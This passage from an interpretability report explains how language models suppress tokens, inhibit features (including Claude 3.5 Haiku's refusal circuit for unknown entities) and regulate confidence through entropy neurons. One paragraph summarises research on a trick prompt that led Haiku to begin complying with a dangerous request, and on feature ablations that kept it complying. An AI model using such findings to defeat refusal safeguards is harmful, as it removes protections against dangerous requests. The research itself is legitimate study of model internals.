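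They also tested how well neuron activations predict whether the next token is "ing". They trained linear probes (simple classifiers) on passages, half of which were followed by "ing". Probes on single suppression neurons were more accurate than probes on single prediction neurons, and about as accurate as the model's own predictions. Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than probes on any single neuron, and some that used prediction neurons were more accurate than the model.

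A neuron that suppresses "ing" is a very good sign that "ing" is coming, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern for year tokens. This is possible because a probe only shows what information a neuron's activity carries, not what the neuron does to the prediction. A probe that answers yes or no also has an easier task than a model that has to choose among 50,257 tokens.

### Copy suppression in a dictionary of features

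Learned features can separate the different jobs that a single component does. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder on the combined output of all the heads in each attention layer of GPT-2 Small. They found features for several known behaviours, including copy suppression.

To find out where a feature gets its input, Kissane and colleagues use direct feature attribution. With the attention weights frozen, the input splits exactly, apart from constants, into one contribution for every head and every position:

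contribution = attention weight × (feature's encoder vector · what the head reads at that position)

Suppose a feature that suppresses "love" has an input of 2.0 on "All's fair in love and", and 1.8 of that comes from head L10H7 attending to "love". The feature is then responding to the earlier occurrence of the word it suppresses, as we would expect in copy suppression. A feature that suppressed "love" because the text was about accounting would get its input from other words.

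A complementary measure uses only the weights. Each decoder vector consists of one slice per head, and a head's share is the length of its slice divided by the total length of all the slices. Researchers can use these shares to list the features a head is most responsible for.

Layer 10 contains L10H7, so its dictionary is the natural place to look for copy-suppression features. The dictionary has 24,576 features, of which 16 were active at once on average. Replacing the layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved 85 per cent of the reduction in loss that the layer provides, measured against replacing its output with zeros. The researchers judged 24 of 30 randomly chosen features interpretable, but the sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 61 to 92 per cent.

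The attribution freezes the attention weights, so it leaves out the part of copy suppression that depends on what the model was about to predict.

We also can't infer the number of heads from the number of features. L10H7 applies one rule to most of the vocabulary, but a dictionary may need a separate feature for each word or group of words. In a smaller model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each promoting a different token. The layer 10 dictionary has fewer features than GPT-2 has tokens, so it can't give every suppressed token its own feature. Some suppression must end up in features for groups of tokens, in combinations of features or in the reconstruction error.

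Conversely, one head can contribute to unrelated features. Kissane and colleagues inspected the top ten features of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. For the other heads, the label "suppressor" may describe only one of the things the head does.

### Negation as a direct test

Negation seems like an obvious use for suppression. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how a model completes prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes tokens related to animals and then suppresses those related to amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it first builds an internal representation of "not an amphibian", which then promotes suitable answers such as "dog".

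Telling whether a component suppressed a token or promoted a competing one requires the separate logits, because the final probabilities can't distinguish the two. Suppose "frog" has a logit of 2, "dog" has 1 and a single token with a logit of 0 stands for everything else. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "frog" lowers its probability from 0.67 to 0.21, while adding 2 to the logit of "dog" lowers the probability of "frog" to 0.26. In both cases the logit difference between "frog" and "dog" goes from +1 to −1.

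Zhou and colleagues wrote 648 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a negation. Each pair had one right answer for the plain prompt and another for the negated prompt. A model was correct if it gave the right answer a higher logit than the other answer, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The last column below gives accuracy on negated prompts after the researchers disabled attention from some layer onwards.

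| Model | Plain prompts | Negated prompts | Negated prompts, late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 65.9% |

Although the models scored poorly on negated prompts, adding "not" moved the logit difference towards the right answer in at least 95 per cent of pairs. The shift was often too small to change the model's choice.

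Some of the shortfall comes from attention heads in the later layers, which promote the answer that would be correct without "not". They raise "frog", for example, because it is associated with "amphibian". Zhou and colleagues disabled attention by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. They call the responsible heads shortcut heads, although they disabled whole layers of attention rather than testing heads individually. They also picked the starting layer that gave the highest accuracy on these same prompts, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

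These heads harm the prediction by promoting a token, unlike L10H7, which harmed it on the indirect object task by suppressing one. So a component isn't necessarily a suppressor just because removing it improves the model.

#### Construction or suppression?

To find where the negation takes effect, Zhou and colleagues worked backwards from the last position in Llama and Mistral. They replaced the attention output of a few neighbouring layers with the output from the plain prompt and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer. In a second experiment, they disabled attention in those layers instead. In Llama, both methods pointed to the layers around layer 14 of 32. A classifier could detect the "not" at the negated word's position by layer 4, well before those layers.

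These experiments show which layers matter but don't distinguish between the hypotheses. The logit difference would shift towards "frog" whether the model stopped constructing "dog" or stopped suppressing "frog".

The researchers applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 and listed the ten tokens each layer promoted most and those it suppressed most. For "not gas", the promoted tokens included "solid", and for "not in Asia", they included "America". When the negated word was "Europe", the suppressed tokens included "Europeans" and "europe". Another language model then judged whether the tokens fitted.

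Promoted tokens related to "not Y" appeared for more than 80 per cent of prompts, and suppressed tokens related to Y appeared for more than 30 per cent. Both kinds were most common at layer 14. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models both suppress Y and construct "not Y", and that construction contributes more.

The gap between 80 and 30 per cent probably overstates the difference. The figures count prompts with at least one fitting token in any of nine layers, so they don't measure how far the logits moved. "Not Y" is also a much broader category than Y. The judging model was instructed to ignore weak connections, but the worked example in its instructions counted "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". With 90 promoted tokens per prompt, some loose matches are likely. Counting the same matches on the plain prompts would show how many arise without negation.

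Features in Llama's later MLP layers provide some further support for construction, though the evidence is thin. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for features that favoured the right answer. They inspected about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts and found 13 interpretable promoting features, covering eight of the prompts. For "operating systems that are not open source", they found one that promotes "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". The tokens that such features suppressed most were mostly uninterpretable.

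### How the balance depends on the unit

In the middle of the network, predictions seem to form mainly through promotion. Geva and colleagues found this for neurons, and the negation study suggests the same for attention. Suppression is easiest to find in early layers, where neurons remove the current token, and in late layers, where neurons and heads lower the scores of tokens that are already candidates. No study here measured promotion and suppression with the same method across all layers and components, so this report cannot give an overall ratio. The closest figure so far comes from Turner and colleagues, who estimated that negative weights accounted for about 30 per cent of the total effectiveness in a one-layer model.

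Any ratio of promoters to suppressors would depend on whether one counts neurons, heads or whole layers. In Geva and colleagues' data, a falling token received about +4.0 from one neuron and −3.6 from another. A count by neuron would record one strong promoter and one strong suppressor, while a count by layer would combine them into a slight promotion of about +0.4. The negation study measured the summed output of all the heads in an attention layer, so it would have missed a suppressing head if another head in the same layer raised the same token by more.

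Learned features don't settle whether a model suppresses a token, because which features are learned depends on what the dictionary has to reproduce. If two neurons' outputs always cancel, a transcoder can match the MLP layer's output without a feature for either neuron, so no feature shows the suppression. The transcoder has to represent both effects if the neurons are active on different prompts, and a suppressing feature may then appear.

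## How do features inhibit other features?

A feature can suppress a token indirectly, by inhibiting another feature that would have promoted that token. In the basketball example from Ameisen and colleagues, however, the basketball features suppress "football" directly, through negative edges to its logit.

As an example with an intermediate step, suppose a model must name Michael Jordan's sport and only two first words are plausible. Without feature R, "Basketball" has a logit of 2, and "I", the start of an apology, has a logit of 0. R adds its activation to the logit of "I". It receives an input of 3 on every question and is active only if its input exceeds 1. When R is active, "I" has a logit of 3, so "Basketball" has a probability of 0.27.

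If we add feature K, which is active on familiar names and contributes −2.5 to R's input, the input falls to 0.5. This is below R's threshold, so R switches off and the probability of "Basketball" rises to 0.88. K causes this rise by lowering the logit of "I" by 3, while the logit of "Basketball" stays the same. The drop of 3 is larger than K's edge of −2.5 because the threshold removes the rest of R's activation.

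If R also had a negative edge to "Basketball", switching R off would raise that logit too. Neuroscientists call this disinhibition, in which something becomes more active because its inhibitor has been inhibited. The signs of the edges along any route through a graph multiply, so a route with two negative edges promotes its target.

Thresholds can also cause an ablation to miss inhibition. If a second feature contributes another −2.5 to R, R's input is −2, and removing either inhibitor raises it only to 0.5, which is still below its threshold. R stays off in both cases, so each inhibitor looks irrelevant when ablated alone.

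### The known-entity circuit

The main example of inhibition between features comes from Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The company's researchers gave it a name unfamiliar to the model, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. It replied with an apology that it could find no definitive record of him. Without the chat format, the same model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". A model trained to continue text naturally guesses, so the researchers looked for a circuit that stops the guess in chat.

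The attribution graph for the first token of the apology contains two competing paths. In one, features related to sports excite features that promote the name of a sport. The other path outweighs it and runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which promote the apology.

Features that are active on nearly any chat prompt directly excite the "can't answer" features, so refusing seems to be the default. "Unknown name" features excite the "can't answer" features further. The "unknown name" features also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because their inputs are the name's tokens and a general feature for first names.

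The model overrides this default when the subject is familiar. When asked about Michael Jordan, it outputs "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features are weak or inactive. The researchers traced the inputs to these features and found negative edges from features for known entities and known answers. Features specific to Michael Jordan excite these inhibitory features.

This resembles disinhibition but may not meet the strict definition. The researchers describe the sports path as outvoted on the Batkin prompt, which means its answer competes with other tokens in the softmax. As in the toy example, switching off the "can't answer" features would then make "Basketball" more likely without raising its logit. Calling the answer itself disinhibited would require evidence that the "can't answer" features lower its logit or inhibit the features that promote it.

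The researchers tested the circuit by changing its features on both prompts:

- Turning up the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport. One of its answers was chess.
- Turning down the known-answer features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not produce a refusal, which the researchers hadn't expected.

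The first two results support the proposed signs. But the interventions had to be very large compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. An intervention that large can show that a path from one feature to another exists without showing that the model relies on it.

### Hallucination as misfired inhibition

This circuit suggests how a model might invent an answer about a real person. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. When they asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous colleague of theirs, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one.

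On the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active and the known-answer features were inactive. On the Karpathy prompt, several of the known-answer features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features. The researchers propose that the model switched off its refusal because it recognised Karpathy's name, although it had not learned the fact in question. Once it began to answer, a famous paper in his field was a reasonable guess.

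Interventions on both prompts had the expected effects. Turning down the known-answer features on the Karpathy prompt made the "can't answer" features more active and eventually made the model refuse to answer. Turning up the known-answer features on the Batson prompt made the model invent a paper, and larger increases had a stronger effect.

The account explains these cases well, but the cases don't show how many hallucinations arise this way. It also applies only to models that refuse by default, since other models could hallucinate without any misfired inhibition.

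### Known and unknown entities in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models and in Llama 3.1 8B. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and prompted the models to complete facts about them. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers then gave each sparse autoencoder feature a score:

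separation score = share of known entities on which it is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

Reversing the subtraction gives the score for unknown entities. To find features that work across subjects, they looked for those with the highest minimum score over the four entity types. In Gemma 2 2B, the best unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men".

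Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example made the model invent facts about a basketball player who doesn't exist. Changing the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama.

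The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse in chat. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that fine-tuning reused an existing mechanism. Their result is consistent with the Haiku circuit, but they didn't test whether the known-entity feature inhibits the unknown-entity one.

An unknown-entity feature can weaken the answer itself by reducing attention to the entity's name. Certain attention heads in later layers, such as L18H5 and L20H3 in Gemma 2 2B, carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to known entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature at the name reduced these heads' attention to the name, even for a known entity, while turning up the known-entity feature increased it.

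An unknown-entity feature could therefore suppress "basketball" by keeping the fact that promotes it from reaching later layers. If known-answer features inhibit such a feature, that would be disinhibition in the strict sense. The Haiku and Gemma studies each support part of this chain, in different models.

### Does the model use these features?

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, reproduced the strong effect of the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, but only by steering the feature far beyond its natural range. Ferrando and colleagues had added a vector with about twice the norm of the residual stream. Adding such a large vector could cause refusals through pathways the model doesn't normally use.

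To test the feature at natural strength, Che and Li paired questions about known and unknown entities. They copied the feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the other one, and measured:

share transferred = rise in refusals after copying / natural difference in refusals between the two kinds of question

For example, if the model refused 60 per cent of questions about unknown entities and 10 per cent of other questions, and copying raised the 10 per cent to 15, the share transferred would be 5 points of the 50-point gap, or 0.1. In the experiment, the known-entity and unknown-entity features each transferred at most a small fraction. An independently chosen refusal direction had an effect at natural values, so the method can detect such effects.

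This weakens the claim that these two features cause refusals on their own, though they could still be part of a larger group. Che and Li also tested a direction that runs from the average internal state for known entities to the average for unknown ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying its value into questions about known entities had a strong effect, but replacing its value in questions about unknown entities had a weak one. In Gemma 2 2B, copying the value had a weak effect and replacing it had a larger one. Redundancy could explain a pattern like Llama's. If several components carry the same signal, adding any one can produce a refusal, but removing it leaves the others in place.

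A direction that detects unknown entities can suppress refusal instead of promoting it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a direction that perfectly separated invented from real entities lowered the logits of refusal tokens, which pushed the model towards making something up. Most of the internal state at that layer had little to do with detection. On the question "Capital of Norlandia?", the logit lens gave about 99 per cent probability to "Nor", because the model was about to copy the invented name.

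Haiku refuses by default, but Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, seems to attempt an answer instead. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked it 784 factual questions. It refused 147, all from after its training cutoff. It never refused obscure questions from before the cutoff, though it got about two thirds of them wrong. A cue such as a recent year seems to trigger its refusals.

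Fine-tuning may explain the difference. Kazei points out that one stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no similar stage.

Kazei also found that pushing Qwen's internal state along a refusal direction could make every response open like a refusal, but only about a third went on to refuse. The rest went back to answering. Forcing the opening words without changing the internal state produced the same proportion of refusals. These results matter for the Haiku circuit because its graph explains only the first token of the apology.

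An unreviewed forum post describes an attempt to find the circuit that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in the base version of Gemma 2 2B. It reports 4,697 transcoder features that were active on this prompt but not on the same prompt about Michael Batkin. Adding these features to the Batkin prompt at twice their normal strength raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, but at five times their normal strength, the probability fell to 1.6 per cent.

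We would expect the first result if the added features included some about basketball, so it isn't evidence of inhibition. Removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect. The base model also has no default refusal for features to inhibit. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Haiku circuit.

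### A default "no"

A similar arrangement may appear when researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness (2026)* identifies "gate" features, which tend to be active just before emphatic "no" answers. These features are active when no concept is inserted, but their activity falls when one is, and the model's responses become more assertive.

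*A mechanistic study of language model introspection (2026)* describes this earlier result as a two-stage circuit, in which "evidence carrier" features inhibit gate features that produce the default negative answer. Evidence carriers would then switch off a default response, as Haiku's known-answer features do. The link between these features and introspection is still a hypothesis. The later study identified a different circuit, made of attention heads, in three model families.

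### Why graphs miss successful inhibition

An attribution graph traced back from "Basketball" on the Jordan prompt would not normally show that the model had inhibited a refusal. The graph contains only active features, so if inhibition has turned the "can't answer" features off completely, they have no nodes.

The missing edges are easy to calculate once we have chosen a target feature, because an edge has a value even if its target is inactive. Choosing the target is harder. Ameisen and colleagues' dictionaries contain up to 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token, so a researcher needs a reason to add a particular inactive one.

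To study the known-entity circuit, the researchers compared pairs of prompts, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features are active for Batkin, so they are candidates for the Jordan graph even though they are inactive there. The negative edges into them can then explain why they are inactive.

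Comparing contrasting prompts narrows the search, but researchers must guess which behaviour the model has inhibited. The comparison also returns features that differ between the prompts for other reasons, and the list can be long, as with the 4,697 features in the forum post. Using many pairs of prompts should help, because features that reflect only one person's name or sport are less likely to recur.

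Ameisen and colleagues suggest another approach that wouldn't require a guess. A researcher could ablate active features one at a time and look for inactive features that switch on, which they describe as "one ablation away" from active. This would find feature R in the toy example with one inhibitor, but not in the one with two. Searching over pairs would take much more computation, since a short prompt with 1,000 active features has 499,500 pairs to try, compared with 1,000 single ablations.

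### The blind spot of co-activation

Virtual weights exist whether or not a feature is active, so studying them across many prompts might reveal inhibition involving inactive features. A strong inhibitor should have a large negative weight to its target. But many of these connections are interference, as with weights between features and tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many led to features with no clear connection to games.

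They reduced this noise by weighting each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active together:

weighted influence = virtual weight × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

This made more of the game feature's connections interpretable, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it doesn't handle inhibition well. An invented example with ten prompts shows why. The source has an activation of 4 on five prompts and 0 on the rest.

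| Target feature | Virtual weight | Weighted influence |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of 2 on the same five prompts | +3 | +12 |
| Activation of 2 on the other five, and 0.5 on one of the source's prompts | −3 | −0.57 |
| Activation of 2 on the other five only | −3 | 0 |

The source inhibits its target most effectively in the last row, where the two are never active together, but the score there is zero. Two features on unrelated topics that never appear together would also score zero. The method is meant to remove interference between such features, but it also discards perfect inhibitors.

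Inhibition and interference differ in what would happen without the source. If the source inhibits the target, removing the source's contribution would raise the target's input above its threshold on some prompts, whereas if the weight is interference, the target would still be inactive. Activation records alone can't show this difference, because they contain only what happened with the source present.

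### Features that lower attention

Attribution graphs also omit inhibition that acts through attention. The graphs hold attention weights fixed, so when a feature reduces a head's attention to a word, no edge represents that effect. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, an ordinary graph would not show that the unknown-entity feature reduces attention to the name.

Holding attention fixed can change the outcome of an experiment on inhibition. Anthropic's researchers studied a trick prompt that got Haiku to begin complying with a dangerous request before refusing in a new sentence that started with "However". Features active at the start of a new sentence promoted "However", while some refusal features suppressed it and promoted a direct refusal starting with "I". When the researchers switched off the new-sentence features and kept attention fixed, the model mostly stopped producing "However" and refused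 directly. When they switched off the same features but let attention change, the model went on complying.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this kind of influence. The researchers broke the vectors at the current position (the query side) and at the earlier position (the key side) into sparse autoencoder features. This splits the attention score, before the softmax, into one term for each pair:

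attention score = sum over pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × QK weight of the pair) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

As with virtual weights, the sign of the QK weight determines whether a pair of features raises or lowers the attention score. This sign depends on both features, so a feature for "yellow" can increase attention to one word and reduce attention to another word with different active features.

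Kamath and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "The color of a banana is yellow?", which it answers with "Yes". If "yellow" is replaced with "red", it answers "No". In the graphs, both answers draw on similar features at the word "banana", so those features don't explain why the answers differ. They differ because different attention heads carry the information. "Concordance" heads excite a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", while "discordance" heads excite a feature for statements that don't fit, which leads to "No".

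The pairs of features explain which heads attend to "banana". Pairs of yellow and banana features raise the concordance heads' attention score for that word and lower the discordance heads' score. Pairs of red and banana features do the reverse. A yellow feature can therefore help keep the "No" route inactive without having a negative edge to any feature on that route.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues turned down one yellow feature and turned up one red feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a larger intervention. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish right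 from wrong answers to "18+5=23?".

A negative term in a position's attention score doesn't necessarily reduce attention to that position, because attention depends only on the differences between scores, just as output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A position keeps its attention if every other score falls by the same amount, and it can lose attention without a negative term if another position's score rises.

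Kamath and colleagues' method gives the terms for every position, including the negative terms, but researchers still have to find the important inhibitory effects by hand. The version that Kamath and colleagues adopted also uses autoencoder features from the residual stream instead of transcoder features, so the edges that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear.

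## Do models contain components that lower their own confidence?

A component can lower a model's confidence in three senses. It can lower the logit of a single token that would otherwise get too much probability. It can flatten the distribution by moving probability from the most likely tokens to the rest. Or it can lower the confidence that the model states, so that it answers "60" instead of "90" when a user asks how sure it is.

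The toy vocabulary shows how much the first two can differ. The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p log p, which is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely.

| Change | Logits of A, B, C | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 |
| Subtract 0.256 from A | 1.744, 1, 0 | 0.606, 0.288, 0.106 | 0.90 |
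| Multiply all logits by 0.8 | 1.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.606, 0.272, 0.122 | 0.91 |
| Subtract 5 from A | −3, 1, 0 | 0.013, 0.721, 0.265 | 0.64 |

Subtracting 0.256 from token A's logit lowers A's probability as much as multiplying all the logits by 0.8 does. The subtraction leaves token B 2.7 times as likely as token C, while the multiplication reduces that ratio to 2.2. Subtracting 5 from A's logit makes the model more confident in B than it originally was in A, so a head that corrects an overconfident prediction can sharpen the distribution.

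Wang and colleagues used "hedging" for attention heads that lower one name's logit, while work on neurons uses it for flattening. Neither effect is in itself better calibration, because whether 0.606 is a better probability for A than 0.665 depends on how often A comes next.

### Does copy suppression correct overconfidence?

Wang and colleagues speculated that hedging by the negative name movers helps GPT-2 Small avoid a high loss when it makes mistakes. This is still a conjecture, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes hedging against overconfident errors as "one hypothesis" for the same heads, L10H7 and L11H10.

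A head that lowers the model's confidence could reduce the average loss even if it usually acts against the right answer. Suppose a model raises a token's probability from 0.95 to 0.99. If that token comes next, the loss falls by only 0.04 nats. If another token comes next, the loss rises by 1.6 nats, assuming the other tokens' probabilities shrink in proportion. The extra confidence therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than about 97.5 per cent of the time.

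McDougall and colleagues showed that L10H7 lowers GPT-2 Small's average loss. When they replaced the head's output with its average on OpenWebText, the loss rose by roughly a hundredth of a nat, from about 3.03. This is causal evidence that the head helps the model predict text, but it doesn't show that the head helps by making the model less confident.

They also measured confidence more directly by comparing the entropy of the final prediction with and without each head's direct contribution. Most heads lower the entropy, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 raise it, L10H7 most noticeably.

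The other measure uses a calibration curve, which plots how often a model is right against the probability it gives. McDougall and colleagues measured how the curve departs from perfect calibration and scored how closely this resembles the departure of a model that is always certain. The score is 1 for that model and 0 for a perfectly calibrated one. A score of 0 doesn't guarantee good calibration, because overconfidence at some probabilities can cancel underconfidence at others. According to their chart, L10H7 reduces overconfidence and most other heads increase it.

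One sentence in the same appendix contradicts the chart. It says that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. The rest of the discussion agrees with the chart, so the sentence is probably a mistake.

If the chart is right, we know that L10H7 lowers GPT-2 Small's confidence on average and moves it towards better calibration. We don't know if the head formed for that reason. The paper's abstract states that suppressing naive copying improves calibration, but McDougall and colleagues add in the appendix that the improvement may be incidental. They discuss three possible reasons why such heads form, without settling on one:

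- **Overconfidence.** The head forms because very high probabilities cost more when they are wrong than they save when they are right. In that case it should help most where an incorrect token had an extreme probability, especially in snapshots of the model from when the head was forming.
- **Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once they have appeared in a text, so early heads learn to copy them too readily, and the negative head corrects this. It should then form at around the same time as the copying heads.
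- **Shared embeddings.** GPT-2's shared embedding matrix pushes it towards predicting the current token again. A head that formed to counter this should attend to the current token early in training. This can't explain copy suppression in Pythia, which has separate matrices.

Dahiya and Blondin found that suppression develops after copying in Pythia, which is relevant to the naive copying explanation. Their finding can't settle whether that explanation is correct, because the heads they studied may not work like L10H7, and a correction for overconfidence could also develop after the copying that makes a model overconfident.

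### What would show a calibrating function?

Better information can lower a model's loss, as can better calibration. Suppose that on 100 prompts only "love" and "war" are plausible, and each is right 50 times. A model that always gives both words a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and has a loss of 0.69. Suppose a new head then lowers the logit of one of the two words by 1.39 on each prompt, which raises the other word's probability to 0.8. If the favoured word is right 80 times out of 100, the model is still perfectly calibrated, but its loss falls to 0.50. This head lowers the loss by suppressing tokens in a way that makes the model more confident.

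L10H7 could be both adjusting the model's confidence and supplying information about which token is wrong. To separate these effects, a researcher could ablate the head and then multiply all logits by a single number, chosen on separate text to minimise the loss. This is temperature scaling, a standard way to correct a model's calibration without changing which token it ranks first. The head would mainly be adjusting confidence if scaling reversed most of the increase in loss from the ablation, and mainly supplying information if it reversed little.

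A calibrating head should also be selective about which logits it lowers. Among predictions to which the model gives a probability of 0.9, some kinds may be right 90 per cent of the time and others only 60 per cent. The head should lower the logits for the second kind and mostly leave the first alone. We can't tell from McDougall and colleagues' scores whether a head does this, because they average over all predictions. L10H7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps, which we would expect if it hedges, but also if it corrects copying imperfectly.

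### Neurons that flatten the whole distribution

Entropy neurons, a small group in the last MLP layer, are the clearest examples of components that lower confidence in general. Earlier researchers had noticed that these neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly affect any token's logit directly. Gurnee and colleagues named them and found that increasing their activations changes the output's entropy more than increasing those of other neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they change the entropy.

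These neurons have large weights. Training normally penalizes large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably doing something useful. Yet according to direct logit attribution, these neurons' effect is nearly the same for every token.

The outputs of entropy neurons have little direct effect because they point in directions that barely change the result of the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding responds to them. The response drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, and entropy neurons write almost entirely to the dozen or so directions after that.

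A vector in those directions still makes the residual stream longer, which affects the logits through the normalisation step just before the unembedding. That step subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. For a vector whose average is zero, this amounts to dividing by its length, up to a constant. Suppose the residual stream has a length of 4 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the new length is 5. After normalisation, everything that was already in the residual stream is 4/5 of its previous size, so the logits shrink to 4/5 of theirs, ignoring constant terms.

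In the third row of the table, the probability of the top token, A, falls from 0.665 to 0.606, and the order of the tokens stays the same. The neuron lowers A's probability without contributing negatively to A's logit, so a calculation that holds the normalisation scale fixed misses this effect.

To test this explanation, the researchers set one neuron at a time to its average activation, and measured the average absolute change in the loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated the ablation while holding the normalisation scale at its original value:

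share of the effect through normalisation = 1 − (change with the scale fixed / change with the scale free)

If ablating a neuron changed the loss by 0.010 nats on average, but by only 0.002 with the normalisation scale fixed, 80 per cent of its effect would come from normalisation. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the scale made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, it greatly reduced the effect, in some cases to a small fraction. This is strong causal evidence that these neurons act through normalisation.

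Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, though the effects varied between models. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating these neurons changed the entropy of the output but rarely the top prediction.

#### Do entropy neurons improve calibration?

The evidence that these neurons calibrate the model is weaker than the evidence for how they work. An average absolute change in loss shows that a neuron affects the loss, but not whether it raises or lowers it.

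Stolfo and colleagues studied how one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, neuron 2378 in layer 11, affects individual predictions. They compared the model's loss with and without the neuron's activation capped at its average. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron is active and reduces the loss. They call this a hedging mechanism.

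But anything that flattens a distribution produces the same pattern. In the toy example, multiplying the logits by 0.8 raises the loss by 0.09 nats if A comes next, but lowers it by 0.11 if B comes next and by 0.31 if C does. Whether this helps on average depends on the true frequencies. If the original probabilities are accurate, flattening raises the average loss by about 0.009 nats, and if the flattened ones are accurate, it lowers the loss by about the same amount. A neuron calibrates the model only if it is more active where the model would otherwise be overconfident.

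Repeated text offers a partial test, because induction heads make the model very confident there. Stolfo and colleagues made 100 sequences, each containing 100 tokens of web text followed by the same 100 tokens again. On the second copy, the model's loss and entropy fell sharply, and the activations of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Capping neuron 2378 at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy on the second by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain.

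The neuron also responds to the induction heads. When the researchers forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token of the text, the neuron's activation fell considerably. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. So heads that raise the logit of a repeated token also excite a neuron that partly reverses the resulting rise in confidence. L10H7 responds to copying too, but it lowers the logit of the copied token itself.

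This shows that the neuron is more active where the model is more confident, which isn't quite the same as being overconfident. In an exact repetition, the copied token is always right, so extra uncertainty mostly raises the loss. Any benefit has to come from natural text, where a repeated phrase sometimes ends differently. The researchers got consistent results on natural repetitions, but they acknowledge relying on proxies for confidence.

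Some entropy neurons raise confidence in this setting. Capping neurons 584 and 2123 in the same layer slightly raised the entropy on the second copy, so these neurons were making the model a little more certain. The term "entropy neuron" therefore describes a neuron that acts through the normalisation scale, whether it raises or lowers confidence.

### Neurons that track how common a token is

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, the overall frequency of each token is a reasonable fallback, so a common word like "the" is a better guess than a rare one like "okapi". Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions tend to be closer to these frequencies when the model is less confident. They then looked for neurons that move the predictions towards or away from the frequencies.

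They represented token frequency as a direction in the space of logits, with one number for every token in the vocabulary:

frequency direction for a token = log of its frequency − average log frequency over the vocabulary

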